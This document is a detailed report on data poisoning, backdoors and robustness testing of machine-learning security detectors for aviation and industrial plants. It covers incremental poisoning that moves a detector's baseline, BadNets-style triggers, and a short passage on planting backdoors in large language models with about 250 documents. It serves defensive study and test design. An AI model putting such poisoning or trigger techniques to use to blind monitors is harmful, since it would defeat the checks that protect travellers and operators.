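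Labels can also be wrong even when no insider has tampered with them. Developers of ADS-B detectors generally treat recorded traffic as genuine because nobody has checked it flight by flight. A detector trained on the Incheon traffic that Park and colleagues studied, for example, would have learned to treat false positions as normal, even though whoever caused the interference was probably not trying to affect the detector.

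### What poisoning can achieve

The crudest result of poisoning is a general loss of accuracy, in which the detector misses more attacks, raises more false alarms, or both. Operators are likely to notice this, but they may respond by raising the threshold or switching the monitor off, which may be what the attacker wanted.

A blind spot is harder to notice because the detector misses one kind of attack and otherwise works as before, so its average test score may barely change. If gradual altitude drift makes up 2% of the attacks in a test set, a detector that misses all of these attacks loses at most two percentage points of its overall detection rate.

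A backdoor makes a detector misjudge an input only when it contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker has chosen. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. It still classified ordinary signs well, so testing it on signs without the sticker would not expose the backdoor, however many signs were tested. The attacker must still be able to present the trigger to the detector, and a sticker would barely show up in an X-ray image.

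### Why operators retrain on recent data

Airlines change their schedules, airports replace scanners, and travellers pack differently in winter and summer. A detector trained on last year's data may raise false alarms on this year's normal activity. Engineers call this change concept drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites research on two recordings made at different times in the same test plant. Drift made a detector trained on the older data useless, and retraining on the newer data solved the problem.

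*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to keep an intrusion detector up to date. Developers can train a new model from scratch on each batch of data, adjust the existing model's weights, or maintain a group of models that balances old knowledge with new. If the new data is unlabelled, the model can label it provisionally. This saves a lot of work, but any attack the detector misses then enters the training data labelled as normal activity.

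The "catastrophic forgetting" in the title is another risk, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. It can create a blind spot without an attacker, so a drop in detection after an update does not prove that someone poisoned the data.

A common safeguard is to exclude from the training data any record that raised an alarm. This stops an attacker from inserting an obvious attack, but not from approaching it in small steps. Each accepted batch shifts the detector's baseline for normal data, so the next batch can deviate slightly more without raising an alarm. Unlike slow drift at the time of use, which exploits a fixed detector's tolerance, gradual poisoning changes the detector itself, and the change remains after the attacker stops sending data.

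### How far a running average can move

Kloft and Laskov worked out how much data this takes for a very simple detector. It computes the average c of all its training points and raises an alarm when a new point x lies further than a radius r from that average:

alarm if ‖x − c‖ > r

The detector updates c after every point it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept a point outside the radius, but can add only points that the detector already classifies as normal.

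An accepted point can lie at most r from the current average. If the detector began with n points and remembers everything, the k-th malicious point can therefore move the average by at most r/(n + k). After i such points, the total displacement D, measured in radii, is at most

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Rearranged, it gives the minimum number of malicious points:

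i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 initial points, an attacker needs at least about 1,718 malicious points to move the average by one radius. Each further radius takes about 2.7 times as many points as the one before, because each new point shifts the average less as the collection grows.

The same memory prevents the detector from adapting to genuine change. If the detector instead keeps the weight of its history fixed at n points, each malicious point moves the average by r/n, and the displacement is i/n. The table compares the two cases for n = 1,000.

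| Displacement | Points needed with unlimited memory | Points needed with a fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The figures in the fixed-memory column apply when each update removes a small part of the current average. Many systems instead discard their oldest record. Kloft and Laskov treat the two methods as essentially equivalent, but discarding the oldest record appears to be worse for the defender. The oldest records are genuine and lie near the original average, so discarding them makes the average easier to move. If the attacker supplies every new point, the displacement is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 until the genuine records run out, and it reaches one radius after only 694 points.

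### The attacker's share of the data

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. If a share ν of it is malicious and the rest is genuine, Kloft and Laskov show that the expected displacement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

This limit holds however long the attack continues, because genuine points pull the average back more strongly the further it has moved. An attacker who supplies 5% of the new data can move the average by only 0.053 radii, and would have to supply half of it to move the average by a full radius. A detector that keeps learning therefore has some protection against poisoning if enough of its new data is genuine.

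The limit assumes that the detector continues to accept the genuine points. If the average moves so far that some of them fall outside the radius, they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops learning when the false-alarm rate exceeds a level α, which gives a slightly higher limit:

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii.

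They tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the detector's boundary, so a real attacker needs far less than a full radius. They calculated that an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of the attack that needed 15.2%, the attacker succeeded when supplying 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

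The agreement is impressive, but it concerns a detector that measures distance from an average. The neural networks in the ADS-B and baggage studies have no comparable limit, because one training example can change their output for quite different inputs.

### Two water-plant studies with opposite results

Experiments on neural networks have produced conflicting results. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) concluded that a type of autoencoder was highly resistant to poisoning. A year later, Kravchik and colleagues poisoned a similar detector with little difficulty.

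Both studies used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks, some of which falsify a sensor reading to make a tank overflow, for example. The detector reconstructs short sequences of the data and raises an alarm when its error stays above a threshold. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and controlled one sensor. The poisoning succeeded only if it hid a planned attack without raising an alarm itself or causing false alarms on normal data.

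In 2020, the researchers tried ten attacks from the recordings and could not hide any of them at full size. They then reduced the size of the attacks and hid four. Three of these failed once the detector used two additional related signals, and the fourth failed when the researchers halved the alarm threshold.

In 2021, the researchers tried seven of the same ten attacks. When the detector examined two time steps at once, their simpler method hid all seven, after 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. With windows of 10, 20 or 30 steps, it hid six of the seven and needed up to 39 sequences. A more elaborate method, which calculates how each poisoned sequence will affect training, did no better on these data, hiding six attacks at the shortest window and four at the longest.

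| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size attacks hidden | 0 of 10 | 7 of 7 with the shortest window, 6 of 7 with longer ones |
| Source of the attack data | Recorded attacks | Imitations of those attacks, applied to normal recordings |
| Size of the attacks, where normal readings span 1.0 | 0.6 to 22.6 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Signals the detector examined | 2, or 4 in some tests | 3 or 4 |
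| Time steps examined at once | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 in one test | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |

The 2021 paper does not discuss the earlier result, so the explanation has to come from comparing the methods. Part of the difference is the size of the attacks. The 2020 set included false readings far outside the range of data the detector had received, and the 2021 set left out the most extreme ones.

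Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. One attack falsifies the level of the first water tank. In 2020, the researchers could not hide even a reduced version of size 0.25 from a detector that examined four signals. In 2021, they used two poisoned sequences to hide a version of size 1.0 from a detector that examined the same four signals over the same number of time steps, with the same threshold.

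The most likely remaining cause is the attack data. The 2020 researchers did not know what the sensors would have shown without the attack, so they had to start their poisoning from altered attack recordings. The 2021 researchers imitated the attacks on normal recordings, so they knew the true values and could move from normal to false in even steps. A real attacker who controls a sensor would also know its true reading, so the 2021 set-up is probably closer to the real threat in this respect. The training procedures also differed in ways that may have mattered, and nobody has repeated one study with the other's data to check.

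### What made poisoning harder

The 2021 researchers also tested some defences. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more poisoned sequences and sometimes stopped the attack. The threshold in the main tests was higher than necessary, since a threshold of 0.05 would still have caused no false alarms on the plant's data. Longer windows also helped and lowered the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83.

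Two detectors with different window lengths, used together, delayed two poisoning attacks longer than either detector alone, but did not stop them. On artificial signals, one attack needed 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector, 5 against the second and 62 against both together. A smaller attack needed 5, 3 and 12, respectively.

Recorded data cannot show how the plant itself reacts to false readings, so Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, used a simulated chemical plant with automatic controllers. They hid four attacks after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. In three cases, the number of alerts fell from between 73 and 276 to zero. In the fourth, it fell from 349 to 7, and the last 7 came just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

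This took much more preparation than poisoning a recording. The controllers responded to each false reading and changed other signals, which could raise an alarm or shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to use many simulator runs to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. Attackers would face a similar problem if they falsified a real aircraft's navigation signals, because the autopilot and crew would respond to the false signals, but not if they only added invented flights to a data feed.

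The 2022 study also tested whether poisoning transfers to a detector that the attacker does not fully know. In the results table, poisoning calculated for one training algorithm succeeded in 16 settings, and the same data worked in 13 of those with a second algorithm and in 9 with a third. The paper's text gives much lower rates, 40% and 28%, apparently because it counts each setting twice. Against a different type of network, the poisoning failed in all 70 tests, although it brought the detector's error closer to the threshold. These results are some evidence for using detectors of different designs, but the tests used only artificial signals.

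More recent research has not settled how common or damaging such attacks would be. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the corruption of training data much less than evasion. It adds that experiments on detectors that keep learning do not show what happens when the original "normal" data is contaminated, which is the situation of an ADS-B detector trained on unchecked recordings.

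### Crowdsourced aircraft positions

None of these experiments involved an aviation detector. How far their results apply to aviation depends on how much of the training data an attacker could supply.

An attacker can reach a crowdsourced ADS-B feed by transmitting false messages to other people's receivers, or by running a receiver and uploading invented messages over the internet. Uploading avoids the risks and physical limits of a radio attack and lets the attacker make the messages look exactly as intended. Comparing data from several receivers can expose false messages, but this works less well where few receivers cover the same airspace.

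One receiver supplies only a tiny share of a worldwide feed, but its influence on a particular model depends on its share of the data from which that model learns. Habler and Shabtai's single-route models, for example, had at most 80 flights each. Four invented flights among 76 genuine ones would be 5% of the data, close to the smallest share at which poisoning worked in Kloft and Laskov's calculations. The two detectors are too different for that figure to carry over directly, but the example shows that dividing data into small sets gives each false record more influence.

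Ngamboé and colleagues trained their models on traffic from particular days. An attacker who knew the dates in advance could concentrate false flights on those days, but would otherwise have to keep sending false flights for months. Developers can make such targeting harder by choosing the dates at random and only after collecting the data.

### Models trained by someone else

Many developers start from a network that another organisation has trained on general images or text, then continue training it on their own data. This saves time and often improves accuracy, especially when data is scarce, as it is for baggage scans. The developers usually cannot inspect all the data used to train the original network and may have no reliable record of it.

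Further training does not necessarily remove a hidden trigger. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network that recognised American road signs and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. When the trigger was present, the new network's accuracy still fell by an average of 25%. If several companies built their screening products from the same poisoned model, those products could therefore all respond to the same trigger.

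For large language models, which some security teams use to read logs, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in all the models tested, which varied widely in size, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, so it is unclear whether 250 documents could also teach a model to dismiss a particular alert. Still, the result suggests that limiting each source's share of the data, which works well for a running average, may give little protection against hidden triggers.

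### New images for baggage screening

A traveller who tries to poison screening software by packing misleading bags has a much harder task. If the Maastricht hold-baggage system ran at 1,800 bags an hour for ten hours a day and the developer trained on every image, an attacker would need to send 900 bags a day through it to supply 5% of the training data.

Images of prohibited items are much rarer, so an insider could have far more influence over them. If a developer adds 200 images of a newly banned object, ten wrong labels affect 5% of the examples. The people who collect, label and approve these images are therefore best placed to create a blind spot.

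Alarm-only screening makes labelling errors harder to find, because nobody checks the bags that the software clears. If the developer then uses images of these bags as examples of harmless luggage, each missed knife helps train the next version to classify similar bags as safe. Staff can reduce this risk by examining a random sample of cleared bags before their images enter the training data, although these checks take up some of the staff time that alarm-only screening was meant to save.

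### Controls on retraining and their costs

Retraining is safest when the operator knows where each record came from, who labelled it and which versions of the model were trained on it. This information, called provenance, lets an operator who discovers a malicious source remove its data and retrain. Keeping it requires storage and discipline, and a crowdsourced network may lose volunteers who want to remain anonymous. Provenance also does not prove that data is true, since an uncompromised receiver will accurately record a false radio message.

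Kloft and Laskov's result gives a direct reason to limit each source's share of the training data. If no receiver can supply more than 5% of the data, one malicious receiver can move a running average by at most 0.053 radii. But an attacker who registers three receivers can supply 15% and move it by 0.18 radii, which would have been enough for 18 of the 20 web attacks. The operator must therefore know which receivers belong to the same person. In a remote region with only three receivers, a 5% limit is impossible, and the operator must choose between a weaker limit and no local data.

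Operators can also quarantine new data before the detector learns from it. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding it for a period such as 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If the rate is too high, the operator stops the updates and returns to an earlier, safe version. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% worked for a detector designed for a rate of 0.1%. The drawback is that learning also stops when normal activity changes, which is when the detector most needs to learn. Someone must then decide whether a new flight procedure or an attacker caused the rise in false alarms.

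This check would probably have missed the poisoning in the water-plant studies, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if normal data raised no alarms. To find a blind spot, the developer has to test the detector on attacks. Before each release, the developer can run the new version on a fixed set of attacks kept out of the training data, and reject it if it misses any that the previous version caught.

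The scores in such a test are more informative than the number of attacks caught. In the 2021 study, the detector's error on some planned attacks fell gradually as the poisoned sequences accumulated, and the detector missed an attack only when the error dropped below the threshold. A developer who tracked the error across versions could have seen the decline before the first miss. The test would also reveal ordinary forgetting. However, the test set needs regular additions and must stay secret from anyone who supplies training data. It also cannot reveal a blind spot for an attack it does not contain or a trigger nobody knows about.

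Staff can also compare each new version of the model with older ones. If a release test allows the running average to move by 0.05 radii from the previous version, twelve monthly updates could move it by 0.6 radii and still pass every test. Comparing each new version with the first trusted one would reveal the total shift. But the old model will also disagree with the new one wherever normal activity has changed, so staff will spend much of their time on harmless differences.

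Retained model versions also let an operator roll back after an attack, but only if one of them predates the poisoning. An operator who keeps six months of versions and discovers poisoning that began eight months ago has no clean model to restore and must train a new one from data of known origin.

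## Testing robustness and the limits of what tests can show

The release tests that guard against poisoning use a fixed set of attacks. They can show that a new version of a detector is worse than the old one, but not how well it would detect attacks by someone who has studied it. To measure that, testers have to act as an attacker with stated levels of knowledge, access and patience.

### A test plan, step by step

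The test plan starts by defining the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. An ADS-B monitor needs separate test results for each kind of attacker, for example an outsider who can reach a single receiver, has read a published description of the detector and never learns whether an alarm sounded, and a former employee with a copy of the model.

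Testers then specify what the attacker may change and by how much, in units that matter to the operation. A usable limit would be "up to 500 feet of altitude, in messages from one aircraft, with a matching vertical rate." A purely numerical limit, like the one in Luo and colleagues' ADS-B study, isn't usable because it isn't expressed in such units. Testing several sizes of change is better than testing one, because a detector that catches every 5,000-foot error may miss every 500-foot error.

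Testers should also choose the measures and the alarm threshold before the attacks begin. Otherwise they could report the detection rate at a low threshold and the false-alarm rate at a high one. Four measures cover most of what an operator needs.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection under attack | Share of attacks flagged, at each size of change | Counting altered inputs that no longer do any harm |
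| False alarms | Alarms per day on normal activity | Quoting a rate per judgement, which looks much smaller |
| Time to detection | Delay between the first false input and the alarm | Averaging only over the attacks that the detector caught |
| Operational effect | Position error, diverted flights or missed items by the time of the alarm | Assuming that an alarm ends the harm |

Average time to detection can be misleading if it covers only the attacks that were detected. If a detector catches eight attacks after ten seconds each and never catches two others, the average is ten seconds and leaves out the two attacks that matter most.

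The next step is to run known attacks, which take few resources and allow comparison with other detectors. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a technical report on testing machine-learning systems that includes metrics for correctness, robustness and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. Tests with known attacks need controls, such as the untuned objects in the X-Adv baggage experiments.

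After that, testers adapt their attacks to the defence. They need to know how it works, and preferably should not have built it. They also need a fixed limit on time and attempts, because failing to find a successful attack means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests several checks on the attack itself. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful, and an attack that improves over many steps should do at least as well as a one-step version. One of the drone studies failed this last check.

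Finally, testers examine the whole operation. A National Academies Press report on explosive detection recommends that testing cover the equipment, software, facilities, personnel and test procedures before the decision to deploy. For a security monitor, this means cutting off its data feed to see whether anyone notices, and following an alarm until somebody acts on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 95% of attacks, 98% of those alarms reach an analyst, and the analyst responds correctly to 60% of the alarms received. The operation then stops about 56% of attacks. Increasing the detection rate to 99% raises the share stopped to only 58%, while increasing the analyst's correct response rate to 80% raises it to 74%.

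### Where tests can take place

No single environment suits every step of the plan.

| Environment | What testers can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Run very large numbers of attacks with full knowledge of the detector | Radio transmission, and any reaction from people or equipment |
| Simulator | Let pilots, controllers and aircraft react, and stage dangerous events safely | Real hardware, and anything the simulation's designers left out |
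| Hardware test bench | Measure real voltages, delays and undocumented behaviour | Most of the aircraft, and differences between aircraft |
| Shielded radio laboratory | Transmit false signals repeatedly without affecting anyone else | Distance, movement, terrain and widely scattered receivers |
| Covert checkpoint test | Test the scanner, software, staff and procedures together | Large numbers of trials, and a clear view of which part failed |

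It makes sense to run adaptive attacks on recorded data first, since a failed attempt uses almost no resources. Testers can then try a few of the successful attacks on a bench or in a shielded laboratory to see whether they still work on real equipment. The anechoic-chamber tests of an ADS-B detector used such a laboratory.

Cost leads independent researchers to use simulators. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on cockpit systems in a flight simulator because flight hardware is extremely expensive and hard to use in isolation. The simulator required some compromises. In one scenario, a false terrain warning sounded, but the altitude display did not show the false reading that would have caused it. A pilot who checked the display would therefore have seen different evidence than in a real attack.

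Researchers cannot test spoofing live in ordinary airspace, because they cannot confine the signal to the test aircraft. The signal could mislead other crews and ground equipment that takes its time from satellites, and most countries prohibit such transmissions. A more realistic test would be more dangerous, because receivers would be more likely to accept the false signal. Researchers can observe jamming that armed forces have already scheduled, but cannot choose its form or timing. Norway's annual Jammertest is a partial exception. The authorities permit jamming and spoofing in a remote area and announce it in advance. This helps to test receivers, but it does not show how crews would react to interference they did not expect.

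Covert checkpoint tests are the most realistic way to test baggage screening. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those checkpoints did not use today's detection software, but the result shows how far performance in daily use can fall below what certified equipment suggests. When an item gets through, testers may need the machine's records to tell whether the software missed it or a screener ignored the alarm.

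Airports can test screeners more often with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of prohibited items into the images that screeners examine. ECAC's *Review of key security initiatives* (2025) reports that its technical task force has endorsed two new guidance documents on the method. Threat image projection measures whether a screener notices the inserted item, but not whether the scanner and software would have raised an alarm for a real one.

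### How unrepresentative equipment distorts a result

The equipment on a hardware bench limits what tests on it can show. For *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses connected a flight-simulation program to a real ground-proximity warning unit, which sent messages over an ARINC 429 bus to a real cockpit display. In this set-up, called hardware-in-the-loop, real equipment reacts to a simulated flight.

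The warning unit sent more kinds of message than the ARINC standard assigns to it. The researchers note that such departures from the documentation are common in avionics. A detector that learned normal traffic from a simulation built to the standard might treat these genuine messages as an attack. One such message per second could cause 36,000 false alarms in a ten-hour flight. Tests on the simulated traffic would not reveal the problem, because the test data would lack these messages too.

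The researchers make a related criticism of Wool and Gilboa Markevich's data, which came from evaluation boards. Every message ended in the wrong parity bit, which receivers use to check for errors, so real equipment would have rejected them all. A detector that read the messages' contents could have learned that normal traffic always fails this check. Wool and Gilboa Markevich's detector examines the shape of the voltage instead, so the parity error probably affected it less than the boards' electronics did.

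Unrepresentative equipment can also make a detector seem better than it is. The attack device on the new bench was a commercial diagnostic tool, and its voltage changed less than a fifth as fast as the warning unit's. The difference was obvious on an oscilloscope. Almost any detector could tell the two apart, but that would be little evidence of how well it would perform against a device built to imitate the warning unit.

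The bench tests did reveal an operational effect that recorded data could not have shown. By replaying genuine warnings, the researchers made the display switch to its terrain page and stay there, so the pilot lost the moving map. The only in-flight remedy they knew of was to restart the display twice. A test that counted only flagged messages would have missed how seriously a few seconds of delay could affect a crew on approach in cloud.

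Even so, the bench only supplies data, and the researchers left training a detector for future work. Their published voltage recordings contain ten messages from the warning unit and three from the attack device. The researchers don't expect the recordings to match any particular aircraft, because cable length and the number of receivers change the signal. Estimating a detector's false-alarm rate across a fleet would require testing it on many aircraft of the same type.

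### What is public about the ECAC tests

Baggage software, unlike the other monitors, has a common official test. ECAC was still preparing its test method for APIDS in June 2022, according to its *Technical Task Force discusses testing methodology for prohibited item detection* (2022). Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe the method as possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for object-detection algorithms. The US Transportation Security Administration joined the wider testing programme in June 2025, so any gap in the method may now matter beyond Europe.

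ECAC (2025) sets out the general procedure in a public list of questions and answers. Equipment with new hardware normally goes through three phases:

- A scoping test, a smaller version of the main test, indicates whether the equipment is likely to pass. If it fails, the manufacturer may make one attempt to change it.
- A detailed statistical test determines whether the equipment meets the standard.
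- An exploratory test measures other features that may matter in operation. It has no bearing on whether the equipment passes.

The manufacturer trains the test centre's staff beforehand but may not attend the test. All of this happens in a laboratory, and the programme does not normally include tests at airports, with one exception for cargo equipment.

ECAC and the EU keep the performance requirements confidential, and manufacturers must ask their national authority for access. After a test, the centre gives the manufacturer provisional results orally, using codes instead of threat names. Publishing the minimum size or detection rate for each item would help a smuggler choose one that the equipment is allowed to miss.

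Some information about testing can still be public. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) publicly described how to measure detection and false-alarm rates with standard sets of bags, and how to check a machine every day with a standard test object. A public description of the kinds of attacker a test covers would reveal much less than a table of detection rates. Without that description, passengers and independent researchers have to trust the authorities that read the full reports.

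Secrecy also hides failures, because ECAC publishes only configurations that pass. For example, a product slightly below the standard with a hypothetical 20% chance of passing each attempt would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. Someone who saw only the published list could not tell this product from one that passed comfortably the first time.

Neither ECAC's questions and answers nor its APIDS list mentions tests in which someone designs a bag to defeat the detector. The closest public hint is a "partial shielding" test in the exploratory phase for explosive detection systems. This suggests some attention to concealment, but it concerns different equipment, and there is no sign that testers adapt to the software. The full APIDS method is confidential, so it may include adversarial tests. The task force's 2026 programme gives no sign of such tests either.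 It concentrates on validating simulants, which are harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, and on common methods for routine testing. ECAC (2026) reports that a draft routine method for explosive detection systems is in preparation. Routine tests can reveal that a machine has deteriorated, but they are not designed to find new ways to fool a machine that is working properly.

When only the detection software changes, ECAC can use a "simulator re-test", which runs the new version on raw scans from an earlier full test of the same hardware. This is quicker than a full test and lets testers compare versions on identical bags. But the stored scans were recorded before the new version existed, so they cannot contain objects designed to evade it. An adaptive physical test would need new bags for each version.

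Such versions can arrive quickly. The ECAC list of 28 July 2026 shows two algorithm versions for the Smiths Detection scanners, under an entry that first appeared in April. A manufacturer that repairs a newly discovered weakness has to request a test, wait for a place and then wait for the reports, which can take another two and a half months by ECAC's indicative timetable. Meanwhile, the old version stays listed, because results lapse only when the standard becomes obsolete. That makes sense for a scanner's ability to find a fixed set of items, but less sense for its resistance to attackers, which can fall even if the product doesn't change.

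### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers put 300 prohibited items through a scanner and the software finds them all. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

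If a monitor misses no attacks in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is just under 1%. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, testers need about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the monitor misses one attack, the required number of trials rises by more than half.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
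|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A covert-testing programme running 20 trials a day would need more than four years to reach 30,000. Small samples are more useful for finding a serious problem than for ruling out a rare one. Seventy covert tests were enough to show that the US checkpoints missed most items, but seventy tests without a miss would have been evidence only that the miss rate was below about 4%.

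The trials also have to be independent. Scanning 30 bags ten times each produces 300 images, but repeated scans of one bag resemble each other. If the correlation between results for the same bag is ρ and each bag has m scans, the number of independent trials that the data is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test uses 300 images, with ten scans per bag and a correlation of 0.5 between scans of the same bag, it has an effective sample size of about 55 independent images. A perfect score would then support a claim that the miss rate is below about 5%, instead of 1%. The same problem affects tests of the other monitors when they use consecutive sections of the same flight or messages from the same instrument.

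Running more trials does not show how the software would handle attacks outside the tested set. The formula assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample of the test attacks, but an attacker looks for exceptions. Suppose the software misses 1 in 10,000 bags of some kind. A traveller who packed one at random would almost certainly be caught. Someone with a copy of the software who could try one simulated bag a second would find a miss in less than three hours on average.

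### A guarantee for every small change

Some defences offer a mathematical proof that covers every change up to a certain size, including those that no tester thought of. The best known is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed detector makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original detector on all of them and returns the most common answer. No change to the input smaller than the following radius can alter that answer:

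R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value.
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the detector gives the most common answer for a noisy copy.
- pB is an upper bound on the probability of the next most common answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

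With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two converted values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. In practice, the probabilities come from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has its own confidence level. By the same arithmetic as for the bags, if all of 299 copies produce the same answer, pA is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

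The proof covers only changes in pixel values that fall within the radius, and a physical attack can exceed it. Take an X-ray image of 500 by 500 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread the change evenly, a radius of 0.58 would allow each pixel to change by about 0.001, far less than anyone could see. Now suppose that a traveller packs one more ordinary object, which darkens 10,000 pixels by 0.2 each. The size of that change is √(10,000 × 0.2²) = 20, about 34 times the radius, so the proof does not cover it.

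With flight data, a robustness proof can guarantee that a detector misses large errors. Suppose a detector receives 15 altitude reports, scaled so that 0 to 40,000 feet becomes 0 to 1. A proven radius of 0.58 allows all 15 to shift by up to 0.58/√15 = 0.15, or about 6,000 feet. If this radius surrounds a genuine record that the detector labels "genuine", the detector must give every false record within it the same label, so it will miss an altitude error of almost 6,000 feet.

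The difference arises because smoothing was designed for cases in which a small change leaves the correct answer the same, as when a slightly altered picture of a knife still shows a knife. Even a small change to a reported position, however, may make it false. A defender therefore wants a large radius around records of attacks, so that small adjustments cannot hide them, but a radius around genuine records that is smaller than any error that could cause harm.

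Adding more noise also makes the detector's original task harder. In the altitude example, a σ of 0.25 means random errors with a standard deviation of 10,000 feet, and few detectors would notice a false altitude among errors that large. Less noise would preserve accuracy but shrink the radius. For slow navigation drift, the limit from a cumulative-sum test is more useful because it is already in metres. Neither guarantee applies if an intruder changes the software or switches it off.

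### Training controllers to recognise false aircraft

A detector's alarm helps only if people respond well to it, and people may also notice attacks that the detector misses. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026), Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues tested a half-day course on ADS-B attacks with eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers. The exercise took place at the Malmö control centre in February 2025, according to SESAR JU, the EU partnership that funded it.

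Each controller completed three 25-minute simulator runs. The first was for practice. Before the second, the controllers had a short briefing on the types of attack, and before the third they watched an animated video explaining how the attacks would appear. There were six types: aircraft that ignored instructions, reported a false altitude and speed, stood still, used a false transponder code, changed heading without instruction or appeared twice.

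Controllers earned 100 points for identifying an attack within a minute, and fewer if they took longer. They lost 100 points for answering wrongly or not answering within eight minutes. The researchers then adjusted the points so that controllers lost fewer for missing attacks that were hard to detect, and divided the total by the number of attacks.

The average score rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third, and seven of the eight controllers improved. The change was statistically significant, but no controller scored above zero in either run, and the best result was −8.

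The average score improved, but it was below −100 per attack in both runs. Under the rules that Hagl and colleagues describe, missed attacks alone could not lower it that far. Unless the penalties accumulated in some other way, the controllers must have made several wrong reports for each real attack, and someone who reported nothing would have scored better than the average in both runs. The study does not give separate figures for misses and false alarms, so it is unclear whether the training helped controllers find more attacks or only made them guess less.

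The study had no comparison group, and Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may come from practice, the video or both. The attacks occurred at random, so the two runs also differed in difficulty. The controllers typed their instructions instead of using the radio. They also worked with traffic at Venice, an unfamiliar airport, because Malmö was not yet in the simulator. One controller said the tools in their normal workplace would help distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. These differences may have made the task harder than it would be at work.

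In another respect the test was easier than real work, because each aircraft had a 30% or 40% chance of being part of an attack and the controllers knew attacks were coming. One controller said it is hard to stay alert at work for something that almost never happens. To find out whether the training lasts, researchers would have to insert a rare attack into a routine simulator session months later, without warning.

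### Pilots under attack in the simulator

Smith and colleagues tested how 30 professional pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 responded to simulated attacks on three systems. One system warns of other aircraft, one warns of terrain, and one guides the aircraft to the runway. The attacks led to abandoned landings, unnecessary manoeuvres and diversions. For each attack, at least a third of the pilots switched the affected system off.

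This supports the earlier concern that an attacker could defeat a monitor by causing false alarms. The pilots had good reason to stop trusting systems that gave false information, but they also lost protection against real aircraft or terrain. Twenty-eight of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable, though their opinion doesn't show whether the training works.

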